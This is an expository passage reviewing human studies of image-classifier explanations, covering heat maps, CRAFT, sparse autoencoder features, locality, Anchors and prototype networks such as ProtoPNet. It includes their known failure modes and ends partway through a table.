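Colin, Fel and colleagues considered three reasons why heat maps failed on the foxes, one of which was that the maps might not be faithful. A common automatic check is to remove the pixels that a heat map marks as most important and record how far the classifier's score for the label falls. A steep fall suggests that those pixels mattered. The fox maps did not differ from the others on this measure. Across methods, the more faithful maps were, if anything, slightly less useful to people, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful.

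The fox maps were no more complicated than the rest, so being too complicated to read could not explain why they failed. The researchers estimated complexity from how well each map compresses as a JPEG, since simpler pictures make smaller files. On the husky task, simpler maps were associated with higher utility.

Mann criticized heat maps because they show people where to look but not what to look for, such as a pointed tip or a broad base on a fox's ear. People can often work out the rule when the highlighted regions of the two classes look different, as when the maps highlight snow in one set of pictures and grass in the other. When the maps highlight similar-looking ears in both sets, people have little information from which to guess the rule.

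The researchers compared the highlighted regions of the two classes using LPIPS, an automatic measure that approximates people's judgments of how similar two images look. The more alike the regions were, the less the heat maps helped, and on the foxes the similarity was high for every method. LPIPS predicted the heat maps' failures much better than the measures of faithfulness did. However, this is only a correlation, and most of it seems to come from differences between three tasks, which also used different classifiers and kinds of pictures.

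If the only problem were a lack of "what" information, supplying it should help with the foxes. *CRAFT* (2022) describes a method that supplies it. CRAFT cuts the images of a class into small crops and finds a few directions that can be combined in different amounts to approximate the activations of every crop. For each direction, it shows people the crops that activate it most, which suggest what to look for. It also makes a heat map for each direction, showing where that direction is active in a given image.

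The CRAFT study used the same three tasks and score. On the huskies, the crops alone had a utility of 1.38, about the same as the best heat maps. Crops and heat maps together reached 1.53, which supports the idea that showing people both where the important features are and what they are works better than showing either alone. On the leaves, the combination scored 1.15, barely above the best heat maps.

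CRAFT scored only 0.87 on the foxes. By the third round, people who had trained with CRAFT correctly predicted 49.4 percent of the fox labels, no better than guessing, while people who had trained without explanations correctly predicted 58.8 percent.

So either the "what" information was not the main thing missing, or the crops did not convey it. The crops generally made sense as sets, since laypeople in a separate experiment could pick the odd one out of five crops 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But a set of fox ears can look coherent without showing how the ears of the two kinds of fox differ. People may also have seen the relevant features and still been unable to predict the labels. The classifier was wrong about half of the foxes, and to predict a mistake a person must know which feature determines the label when two point to different ones, which pictures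 of single features do not show.

### Later versions of the prediction test

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 465 participants and a new kind of explanation. Their method picks out the few features that contribute most to a label and searches for the part of the image each one depends on. It blurs a candidate region and accepts it only if this lowers the feature's activation below a threshold. Participants saw boxes around the accepted regions. The leaf pictures were no longer available, so the researchers used otters and beavers instead, and they increased the number of training images to 5, 10 and 15 over the three rounds.

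VisionLogic had a utility of 1.25 on the huskies, 1.10 on the otters and beavers, and 0.98 on the foxes. Only the husky result was significantly better than having no explanation, though on the otters and beavers VisionLogic was significantly better than CRAFT and an older method called ACE. Again, no method helped on the foxes.

A utility score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do unaided. In the otter task, people without explanations averaged 89 percent, so the highest possible score was 1.12, and 1.10 is close to that limit. In the fox task, people without explanations averaged 86 percent, compared with 60 percent in the original study. The 2025 fox task was apparently much easier, even though it had the same name, so comparing utility scores directly between the two studies would be a mistake.

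The same method can score very differently in different studies. On the huskies, CRAFT scored 1.53 in the study that introduced it and 0.89 when Geng and colleagues tested it, a drop in accuracy from about 94 percent to 61 percent. The two studies used different participants and showed them different numbers of training images. Geng and colleagues also presented every method's explanations as boxes to keep the comparison fair, which may have removed some of what CRAFT's crops are supposed to show. In each study, the researchers' own method scored best on the huskies, so a comparison by a group with no method of its own would be more convincing.

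### How much does faithfulness matter?

The faithfulness scores of heat maps did not predict how useful they were, which is surprising because people should learn more from right explanations than from wrong ones. But the methods also differ in how their maps look, so a faithful map may be harder to read for unrelated reasons. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by changing only the faithfulness of the map. The study used line graphs instead of photographs so that the 200 participants could not rely on what they knew about animals. The researchers also simulated the classifier, so they knew exactly which part of each graph determined the label.

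Every graph in class A contained an added peak, and every graph in class B contained an added dip. Random rises and falls of about the same size surrounded the added peak or dip, so participants needed the heat map to find it. The map marked only its position, and participants had to work out for themselves that a peak meant one class and a dip the other. They practiced on 20 graphs, learning the right answer after each, and then predicted the labels of 20 more. The test graphs also had heat maps, but these could not reveal the class because the position of the peak or dip was unrelated to it.

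When the heat maps were in exactly the right place, participants predicted 69 percent of the labels correctly on average. When the maps overlapped the right place by 85 percent, average accuracy was 62.5 percent, but the results varied too much to tell whether this was a real drop. Accuracy fell to 54 percent at 70 percent overlap and was about the same at 55 percent overlap.

Badly misplaced heat maps harm people's predictions, which is compatible with what Colin, Fel and colleagues found. Baer and colleagues point out that the methods in such comparisons often had similar faithfulness scores, and that differences in complexity may have hidden any effect. A large error in a heat map probably matters a great deal, but a small gain on an automatic measure is little reason to expect people to predict better. We can't be sure how far this applies to photographs, because a person who sees a heat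 map slightly to one side of a dog's face will probably guess that the face is what matters.

Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy only when the heat maps were completely correct. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones (an average of 2.95 versus 2.32 on a four-point scale). Confidence can therefore be informative, but someone using a real classifier usually cannot check whether its heat maps are correct, and so cannot tell when to trust their own confidence.

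Even perfect heat maps helped only some people. Participants who saw them tended either to predict very well or to stay near chance. Afterward, the researchers asked everyone what pattern the classifier used. Of the 51 people who had seen perfect maps, 14 mentioned peaks and dips, 31 named something else (such as the graph's overall trend), and 6 named no pattern.

Some participants predicted the labels accurately but described the wrong pattern. They may have known more than they could put into words, like the chicken sexers. They may also have relied on a different cue that usually gave the same answer, like a viewer who mistakes the birch feature for a reddish breast.

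## What makes a model's features easier to understand

In the line graphs that Baer and colleagues used, the feature was a peak or a dip, which anyone can see once they know to look for it. The features of real classifiers vary much more, and some may be hard to recognize no matter how carefully researchers present them. The difficulty depends partly on how the model learned its features and partly on where researchers look for them, since a direction may be easier to understand than a unit.

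### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns from the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns the activations a in one layer, for one image or patch, into a much longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original activations from that list as closely as it can. In slightly simplified notation, Chiaburu and colleagues give the two steps as

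z = σ(W(a − b) + c)

â = Dz + b

W and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and σ is a function such as the ReLU. Each column of D is a direction, and the matching number in z is the feature's activation, the amount of that direction in the rebuilt activations â.

Training adjusts the weights and constants to make a certain quantity as small as possible on average. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give its standard form:

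‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in z, weighted by λ, which the researcher chooses. This penalty has the side effects of shrinking activations and leaving some features permanently inactive. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) starts from top-k SAEs, which avoid the penalty by keeping only the k largest numbers in z and setting the rest to zero.

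Neither version involves people, and both can easily produce features that no person would choose. Suppose a layer has two units, one for a reddish breast and one for birch bark, and a robin in a birch gives them activations of 3 and 4. An SAE can rebuild these activations exactly with two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), at a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, or with the single direction (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length, at a penalty of 5. If most robins in the training pictures sit in birches, the second solution scores better on the SAE's training objective, but it merges the two properties that a person would most want to tell apart.

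*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this merging among the known failures of SAEs. An SAE may also do the opposite and split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Or a general feature may miss some cases, as when a "bird" feature stays inactive for robins because a separate robin feature covers them.

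Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs can recover directions that are known in advance. They built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. In the more realistic version, some directions were active far more often than others. All four SAEs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but the Top-k SAE recovered only 43 percent of the true directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. The directions the SAEs found were almost all common ones, so an SAE that rebuilds activations fairly well may still miss most of the rare features.

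### Directions compared with units

Directions could be easier to understand than units despite all these faults. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues compared the two in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), using the test in which people choose between two new images. For each of 80 units in ResNet-50, they took the 300 images that activated it most, broke down the whole layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They found the directions with CRAFT's method, which allows no negative numbers, rather than with an SAE.

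People chose correctly in 83.5 percent of trials with directions and 78.8 percent with units. A second experiment made elimination harder by matching the kinds of object in the weakly and strongly activating images. The gap widened, with 85.1 percent correct for directions and 76.2 percent for units. In VGG16, an older network, the figures were 81.5 percent for directions and 77.1 percent for units. The directions influenced the classifiers' labels at least as much as the units did, so weaker influence does not explain why they were easier to understand.

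People also found directions easier to understand in later layers than in earlier ones, but the researchers found no reliable trend for units. This fits the superposition hypothesis if later layers pack more features into each unit. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another old network, directions that capture as much of the variation in activations as possible were also easier to understand than units.

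The gains are real but modest, and the matching of object types worked only partly, as Colin and colleagues acknowledge. Each direction also came from images selected using one particular unit. The experiment therefore shows that splitting a mixed unit into separate directions helps people, but it is weaker evidence that they would understand the thousands of directions an SAE finds in a whole layer.

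### Pointing at a feature and naming it

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues used SAEs to compare six patch-based networks called vision transformers. Two, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised models, which learned from labeled images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on very large collections for many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B, so it is the fair supervised model to compare them with.

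Foundation models don't assign ImageNet labels by themselves, so the researchers added a final weighted sum to each model and trained it to do so. This let them measure how much each SAE feature contributed to a label. They picked one image from each of 559 broad classes and, for each image, the three features that contributed most. This gave 1,677 trials per model, with between 545 and 1,305 different features depending on the model. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

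In the pointing task, a participant studies the explanation of a feature and then clicks on a new image where they expect the feature to be. The researchers look up the value at that spot in the new image's heat map, which the participant does not see. The raw value would be misleading, because a feature that covers half the picture is easy to hit and one that covers only a beak is easy to miss. The score therefore compares the click with the heat map's own average. Let p be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the one at the click, and let m be the same share for the average value. The score s is

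s = 0.5 − 0.5 · (m − p) / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose the average value is higher than the values of 60 percent of the pixels, so m = 0.6. A click at p = 0.9 scores 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.3/0.4 = 0.875. A click at p = 0.3 scores 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.3/0.6 = 0.25. A click on a spot with the average value scores 0.5, which the study treats as chance.

Someone who clicks at random is equally likely to land on any percentile, so their expected score is 0.75 − 0.5m, or 0.45 in this example, rather than exactly 0.5. If a feature is so small that 80 percent of the pixels fall below the average, the expected score is 0.35. A more serious problem is that participants who ignore the explanation and click on the main object might still score quite well, because features that matter for the label often lie on it. A comparison group without explanations would show how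 much clicking on the main object raises scores.

In the naming task, other participants saw the same explanations, wrote a short description of each feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for fit and agreement. To measure fit, they cropped each of the nine example images around the peak of its heat map and used CLIP to score how well the description matched the crops. To measure agreement, they calculated how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Neither score compares the description with the feature's activations on new images. If everyone described the birch feature as "tree trunk", the descriptions would score well on both measures, even if the feature didn't respond to any other kind of tree.

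| Model | Learned from | Pointing (out of 100) | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

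ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on pointing, fit and agreement. The differences in fit are small partly because the scale is narrow: descriptions paired with the wrong feature average 0.19, and the best scores are around 0.35. ViT-B's lead is perhaps unsurprising, since supervised models learn from categories that people chose and named. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. Low scores alone can't show this, because a feature may be hard to understand without working especially well.

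People's high confidence about DINOv2's features was misplaced in the naming task too, since their descriptions agreed the least and fit the images second worst. SigLIP's features also scored badly, but people were least confident about those. Confidence would therefore have been a reasonable guide to how well people understood SigLIP's features, but not DINOv2's.

The supervised models' lead depends somewhat on the method used to make the heat maps. The researchers rescored the same clicks against heat maps from a second method, HSIC, and ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. DINOv3 and CLIP both moved ahead of ViT-S, while DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed at the bottom. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that DINOv2 and SigLIP have features that are harder to locate, but less safe to extend that to foundation models in general.

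The evidence is mostly against the SAEs having caused these differences by working better on some models than on others. SigLIP's SAE rebuilt activations best, and those of ViT-S and ViT-B rebuilt them equally well even though the two models' pointing scores differed by almost six points. The researchers also trained a second SAE on each model from a different random start and looked for the same features. About 84 percent of DINOv2's features reappeared, the highest share of any model, compared with 50 percent of CLIP's. A feature can evidently be stable without being easy to find in a picture. When the researchers counted only the stable features, both supervised models still ranked above the others.

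### Features that stay in one place

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that might explain the scores. The strongest was locality, meaning how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. They measured it with a formula by Hoyer. For a heat map x with n pixels,

H(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if all pixels have the same value and 1 if a single pixel has all the activation. With four pixels, for example, the map (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (2 − 4/2) / 1 = 0 and the map (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (2 − 1) / 1 = 1. The map (1, 1, 0, 0) falls in between, at about 0.59.

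Across the six models, average locality correlated at 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with the fit of descriptions and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense because a heat map that marks only the beak in nine pictures of birds leaves few things the feature could be, while one that covers the bird, the branch and half the sky makes the viewer guess what those regions share. Random clicking does not explain the correlation with pointing, because random clicks score lower on concentrated features.

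The study's methods may explain part of the correlation between locality and the three scores. The researchers used the same kind of heat map to calculate locality, score the clicks and choose the crops for judging descriptions. Agreement is the only score that does not use the heat maps directly, and its correlation with locality is the weakest of the three, though still high. Participants also saw the heat maps, so a concentrated map may be a clearer explanation, whatever the feature is like.

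H also doesn't depend on where the active pixels are, so ten adjacent pixels on a beak and ten scattered over the whole picture give the same value. The researchers therefore measured how well the heat maps compress, since maps with a few solid patches make smaller files. Models with more compressible maps tended to score better, but the relationship was statistically significant only for agreement.

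Developers may be able to make features easier to understand by training models to learn more local ones. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and people located its features much better than DINOv2's (79.6 versus 71.0). The two models also differ in other ways, so a proper test would train the same model with and without the part of the objective that encourages locality.

### Agreement with people's sense of similarity

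The other property that correlated with the scores was how well a model agreed with people about which things are broadly alike. Researchers usually measure this by showing people three images and asking which is the odd one out. The answer depends on broad categories when the images show a buffalo, a spider and some grass, but on fine detail when they show three butterflies. The model's odd one out is the image left over after pairing the two with the most similar activations, and a random choice would match a person's a third of the time.

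Colin, Oliver and Serre report in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* that the same six models' agreement on broad judgments ranged from 40.8 percent for SigLIP to 50.7 percent for CLIP, and correlated with pointing scores at 0.84. Agreement on fine judgments was higher, between 83.5 and 87.8 percent, but did not predict pointing scores.

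However, ViT-B scores more than six points higher than CLIP in pointing, even though the two agree with people's broad judgments almost equally often (50.6 and 50.7 percent). The correlation also falls to 0.77 when calculated from the models' ranks instead of their scores, and six models are too few to distinguish that from chance. A second set of broad judgments gave correlations between 0.60 and 0.71 with the three measures, none of them significant.

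As far as six models can show, the intelligibility of a model's features was not related to its accuracy on ImageNet or its success at dividing images into labeled regions or telling which parts of an image belong to the same object. Whether a model relied on the same parts of an image as people do also made no clear difference. That last result fits Mann's point about heat maps that two viewers can look at the same place and see different things.

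Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely unrelated, but the data can't support a conclusion that strong. How well models divided images into regions had a correlation of −0.77 with how well descriptions fit, which would be a considerable trade-off if it held up in more models. The study compared eleven properties with three measures, and one or two of those 33 correlations would be expected to look significant by chance. The correlations for locality probably aren't due to chance, since they were strong for all three measures. But the six models also differ in many other ways, and those with more local features may just happen to share people's broad categories.

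### Can a computer stand in for the viewer?

Answering the question requires more than six models, and human experiments on dozens of models would be expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed an automatic index of interpretability and validated it against people's choices between images. In another approach, first used to study language models, a language model explains a feature, and researchers then check whether the explanation predicts the feature's activations.

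Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this approach to images. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a captioning model describes the texture, shapes and colors in each square. A language model reads the captions for five images that strongly activate the feature, together with the activation in each square, and proposes an explanation of what the feature responds to. It then uses this explanation and the captions for ten more images, five strongly activating and five random, to predict the activation in every square. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so it is high only if the explanation works on new images, as in a test of human transfer.

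To see whether the score matches human judgment, the researchers gave 16 people a similar task with two features, which responded to branches and water. Across 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62. With so few images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The test was also fairly easy because both features are easy to name.

They then calculated the automated score and six standard measures for 27 combinations of model, dataset and SAE type. Every SAE rebuilt the activations well, but the score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. It did not correlate strongly with any of the standard measures, including the monosemanticity score, which is higher when the images that strongly activate a feature resemble one another. Most of the standard measures did not correlate strongly with one another either. One of the few strong correlations was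 that sparser SAEs had more similar directions, although in theory the directions should be both sparse and nearly at right angles.

The automated score is not necessarily more accurate than the others, because captions discard a lot of visual information. A caption of one square probably can't convey a transition between fine and coarse texture, so a high-low frequency detector might get a poor score even though people can learn to spot what it responds to. With all three types of SAE, the automated score on the ImageNet pictures was higher for DINOv2 than for the supervised transformer, the opposite of what Colin and colleagues found with people. The two studies trained their SAEs differently, so the comparison is loose, but the disagreement is a reason not to replace people with the score yet.

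Because the measures disagree, improvements to SAEs are hard to interpret. Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty that discourages weak activations in Top-k SAEs. In one supervised transformer, this raised the average monosemanticity score from 0.35 to 0.47 without making the rebuilt activations worse. The features also became more specific to single ImageNet classes. The features may well be better, but the researchers did not test them on people, and a feature that responds to only one class is not necessarily easier to recognize.

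### Checks against random features and known concepts

A good measure should at least give a trained SAE a higher score than one that has learned little. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on language models by preventing parts of the SAE from learning. When each direction had to stay near its random starting point, the SAE's features still averaged 0.88 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

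Random features may still be harder to understand than trained ones. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees and still count as "near", and the encoder was free to learn when each feature should be active, which determines the examples a person sees. When the researchers froze the encoder's weights instead, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7. They also compared example images from trained and random SAEs on CLIP. Some trained features were clearer in two of the four layers, but many in the other two remained ambiguous.

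The experiment shows that features can be easy to understand without being faithful to the model. A person might learn to spot an SAE feature perfectly and still learn little about the classifier, if the feature came from the SAE rather than the classifier. Colin and colleagues partly guard against this by choosing features that contribute to the label, but a direction that mixes two of the model's features would also contribute.

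Klotz and colleagues compared SAE features with concepts that people had already marked in images, such as the color and pattern of each part of a bird. For each concept, they looked for up to three SAE features that were active in the images showing it. They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a plain or spotted breast, and checked whether the matching features responded to the difference. This distinguishes a feature for the spotted breast from one for something that usually appears with it, which is often impossible with ordinary photographs.

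Their score for such edits is the average change in the features for what the edit added, minus the average change in the features for what it removed. For example, if the "spotted" features switch on in 40 of 100 pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 30, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. This measure was close to zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, as it should be. The monosemanticity score, however, differed little between trained and untrained SAEs.

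On the bird pictures, larger Top-k SAEs matched the marked concepts better up to about 2,000 features, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. With more features to choose from, it is easier to find some that are active in the right images for reasons other than the concept itself. All the SAEs matched the concepts much less well than simple classifiers that Klotz and colleagues trained directly on the model's activations, one for each concept. The activations therefore contained information about the concepts that the SAEs did not separate into corresponding features.

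The test covers only concepts that someone has already named and marked. A feature for the transition between fine and coarse texture would match none of the bird annotations, even though people could understand it. The score is therefore better evidence that an SAE has found familiar concepts than that its other features can't be understood.

### Training on human similarity judgments

If models that share people's broad categories have clearer features, training models on human judgments of similarity might help. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, they first trained a "teacher" model to imitate human judgments, then used it to align other models. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that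 the aligned models became more robust and better at generalizing.

Those improvements are in the model's own performance and do not show that a person can recognize its features more easily. Colin, Oliver and Serre describe the hope that alignment will make models more interpretable as "largely untested". Their correlation between broad agreement and pointing comes from models that differ in training data and objectives as well as in how they group objects. A better test would compare aligned and unaligned versions of the same model. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* makes this kind of comparison within families of models and treats the effect on visual features as an open question.

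The effect may not be large, however, because a similarity judgment concerns whole images and does not reveal what the person based it on. Someone who groups a robin with a sparrow instead of a teapot might be thinking of feathers, beaks or that both are alive. A model could learn to make the same choice using any of these, or a mixture that no one would recognize. Training on such judgments constrains the distances between images, but many sets of features can produce the same distances.

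It is also unclear which kind of training produces human-like categories. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human judgments of 1,854 objects. CLIP models matched people best on individual objects, and both CLIP and supervised models matched them well on broad categories. Models that learned from images alone did worse, but still better than chance on broad categories. This suggests that language helps. However, SigLIP also learned from images and text, and it agreed with people's broad judgments the least of the six models that Colin and colleagues tested.

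## Image patches and prototypes that do not match as people expect

An explanation that shows a piece of an image doesn't identify which property of that piece matters, just as a judgment that two images are similar doesn't identify what makes them similar. If the explanation marks a patch of birch bark as important, the viewer still has to decide whether a match in another photograph could be any birch, any white trunk, or only bark with the same black marks.

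### Patches that keep the label the same

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a method that explains one label at a time with a rule, called an anchor. The rule lists parts of the input that are enough to produce the label, so changing the other parts almost never changes the label. For example, when a program labels the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor is that the words "not" and "bad" both appear. The program will also label nearly all similar sentences containing both words as positive.

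For a photograph, the method divides the image into patches and looks for a set of patches A that is enough for the label. To test a set, it leaves those patches as they are and lays another picture over the rest. Repeating this with many pictures gives two quantities:

precision(A) = share of altered images that get the original label, among those that keep the patches in A

coverage(A) = share of all altered images that keep the patches in A

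A set qualifies as an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95. In the simplest version of the search, the program starts with no patches, tries adding each one, keeps the addition that gives the highest precision, and repeats until the set qualifies. Because the program estimates precision from a sample of altered images, it draws more of them when the result is close. Among sets that qualify, the method gives priority to those with greater coverage.

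In the invented robin classifier that relies on the birch, bark has a weight of 3, a reddish breast has a weight of 1, and the bias is −2. Keeping the trunk guarantees a score of at least 1, so the trunk alone is an anchor with 100 percent precision. Keeping only the breast gives a score of −1, unless the covering picture contains a birch.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from the Inception-V3 classifier, in which the anchor for "beagle" consists of several parts of the dog. The classifier still predicted "beagle" with more than 90 percent confidence when the altered images put those parts underwater, in the sky or on a human body. The anchor therefore shows what the classifier does not need, including some things a person would have thought essential.

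In a user study, people with anchors predicted a model's behavior on new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than people with other explanations or none. Ribeiro and colleagues claim that the main advantage of anchors is that users know exactly when each rule applies. This is true of a rule such as "a credit score of 649 or less means a bad loan", because anyone can look up the next applicant's score. The statistician Christoph Molnar objects in his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* that people cannot check images like this, because there is no obvious or universal way to compare a patch in one image with the patches in another.

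Coverage is measured on altered versions of a single photograph, so a patch counts as present only when those exact pixels are kept. If the program keeps each patch half the time, any single patch has a coverage of 0.5 and any pair has 0.25, whether the patches show bark or sky. Coverage therefore doesn't measure how many other photographs the rule applies to, and a precision of 95 percent on the altered images doesn't guarantee the same precision on other photographs of birches. Coverage for a sentence has the same limitation, but a reader can easily look for the word "not" in other sentences.

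A computer could do the matching instead. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) describes a method that takes a few images in which people have labeled the parts and finds the same parts in other images by comparing activations from several layers of a network. The explanation can then show how much a named part, such as a long, heavy, curved beak, contributes to the label "Wood Stork". This gives people a rule they can apply, but only for parts that someone has labeled. It also assumes that the network matches parts as a person would.

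### How a prototype network compares patches

Prototype networks rely on the same assumption but make the comparison part of the classifier. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained the best-known one, ProtoPNet, to recognize 200 bird species. ProtoPNet stores pieces of training photographs, called prototypes, and classifies a new bird by how closely its parts match them.

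An ordinary network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 positions has a vector, which is a list of between 128 and 512 numbers, depending on the version. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all, and each is a vector of the same length. For every prototype p and every position z, the classifier adds up the squared differences between the two vectors to get a squared distance d², then converts it into a similarity score:

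s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the vectors are identical. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The highest of the 49 scores becomes the prototype's activation for the whole image. For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the head of another clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954, and the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447.

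The score for each species is a weighted sum of these activations. Training starts with a weight of 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, and later pushes the negative weights toward zero. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a stored head with an activation of 6.499, and the wing matched a stored wing with an activation of 4.392. At the starting weights, these two matches would add about 10.9 points to the score for that species.

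To show a match, the program enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring 5 percent of pixels. The viewer sees this rectangle next to a similar one from the training photograph. Because the cutoff depends only on the scores in the same grid, the program can draw a rectangle even when nothing in the photograph matches the prototype well.

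During training, the program pulls at least one patch of each photograph toward a prototype of the photograph's species and pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training patch from the same species, so that each prototype can be shown as a picture. Chen and colleagues argue that the explanations are faithful because the classifier uses the comparisons between patches and prototypes to reach its label. Switching from an ordinary network to ProtoPNet lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8 percent.

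Viewers are right that the similarity scores determine the label, but they see rectangles of pixels, while the classifier computes the scores by comparing vectors. The display works only if patches with similar vectors also look alike and each box contains the part of the image that produced its score.

### Similar vectors, different appearance

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that people can interpret ProtoPNet only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and patches that look similar to a person are also scored as similar. They tested both conditions on bird photographs.

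In the first experiment, they started with a photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the head. They then added noise to the relevant patches to lower the prototype's score at the head and raise it elsewhere. The noise changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3 percent, which people could not see. In one example, the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach, and its score there was even higher than it had been at the head. The classifier still labeled the bird correctly, so checking the label would not have revealed the problem with the explanation.

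The researchers tested this on 200 photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. They could move the match for at least one of the five in 99.5 percent of the photographs with one version of ProtoPNet and 93 percent with another. Any new position counted as a success, so the new matches were not necessarily absurd. Training on images with added noise cut the rates to 34 and 27 percent, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 percentage points in both versions.

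Few users would encounter such carefully chosen noise, so the second experiment is more relevant to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed their photographs as JPEG files, which leaves small traces that people barely notice. A hospital could introduce a similar difference by accident if it collected its images of different diseases from different sources.

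The three classifiers they trained were 80 to 82 percent accurate on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45 to 50 percent accurate on the originals. Half of the species had the same photographs in both tests, so accuracy on the others must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The highest-scoring matches also became much weaker, and other prototypes often took their place. Yet the display showed only parts of birds, with no sign that compression mattered. Someone who trusted it would expect the classifier to do just as well on the original photographs.

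This problem was easier to reduce. When the researchers compressed a random half of the training images, regardless of species, accuracy was between 76 and 78 percent on the originals and at most about two points lower on the mixed set. This is close to the accuracy of ordinary ProtoPNets, so most of the accuracy the classifiers lost had come from relying on compression. The best matches also became more stable, but still changed somewhat.

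### When the box leaves out the cause

Even if patches with similar vectors always looked alike, the box could be in the wrong place. Each layer of the network combines information from neighboring positions, so by the last layer a vector may depend on much of the photograph. The box marks the vector's position on the grid, not the pixels that influenced it. A box around a robin's head may have a high score partly because of the birch behind the bird. The box on the training photograph has the same problem.

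Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the pixels outside a prototype's box can affect its score. For each test photograph, they found the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10 percent of pixels. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, to lower that prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, these changes would not affect it.

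They recorded how far the score fell and how far the box moved. To calculate the movement, they divided the area shared by the old and new boxes by the total area the boxes cover, then subtracted the result from 1. For example, if two boxes of equal size overlap by half, the shared area is a third of the total and the movement is 67 percent.

They also tried to fix the problem during training. They ran each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside one prototype's box covered, and penalized any difference between the two grids of scores. Separately, they covered random rectangles in half of the training images with gray or noise. The table gives the results for four kinds of prototype network, using the best version of the fix for each. ProtoPool shares its prototypes among species, ProtoTree runs a series of yes-or-no checks for whether a prototype is present,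 and TesNet measures similarity by projecting one vector onto another rather than by the distance between them.

| Model | Score fell (%) | Box moved (%) | Accuracy before change (%) | Accuracy after change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
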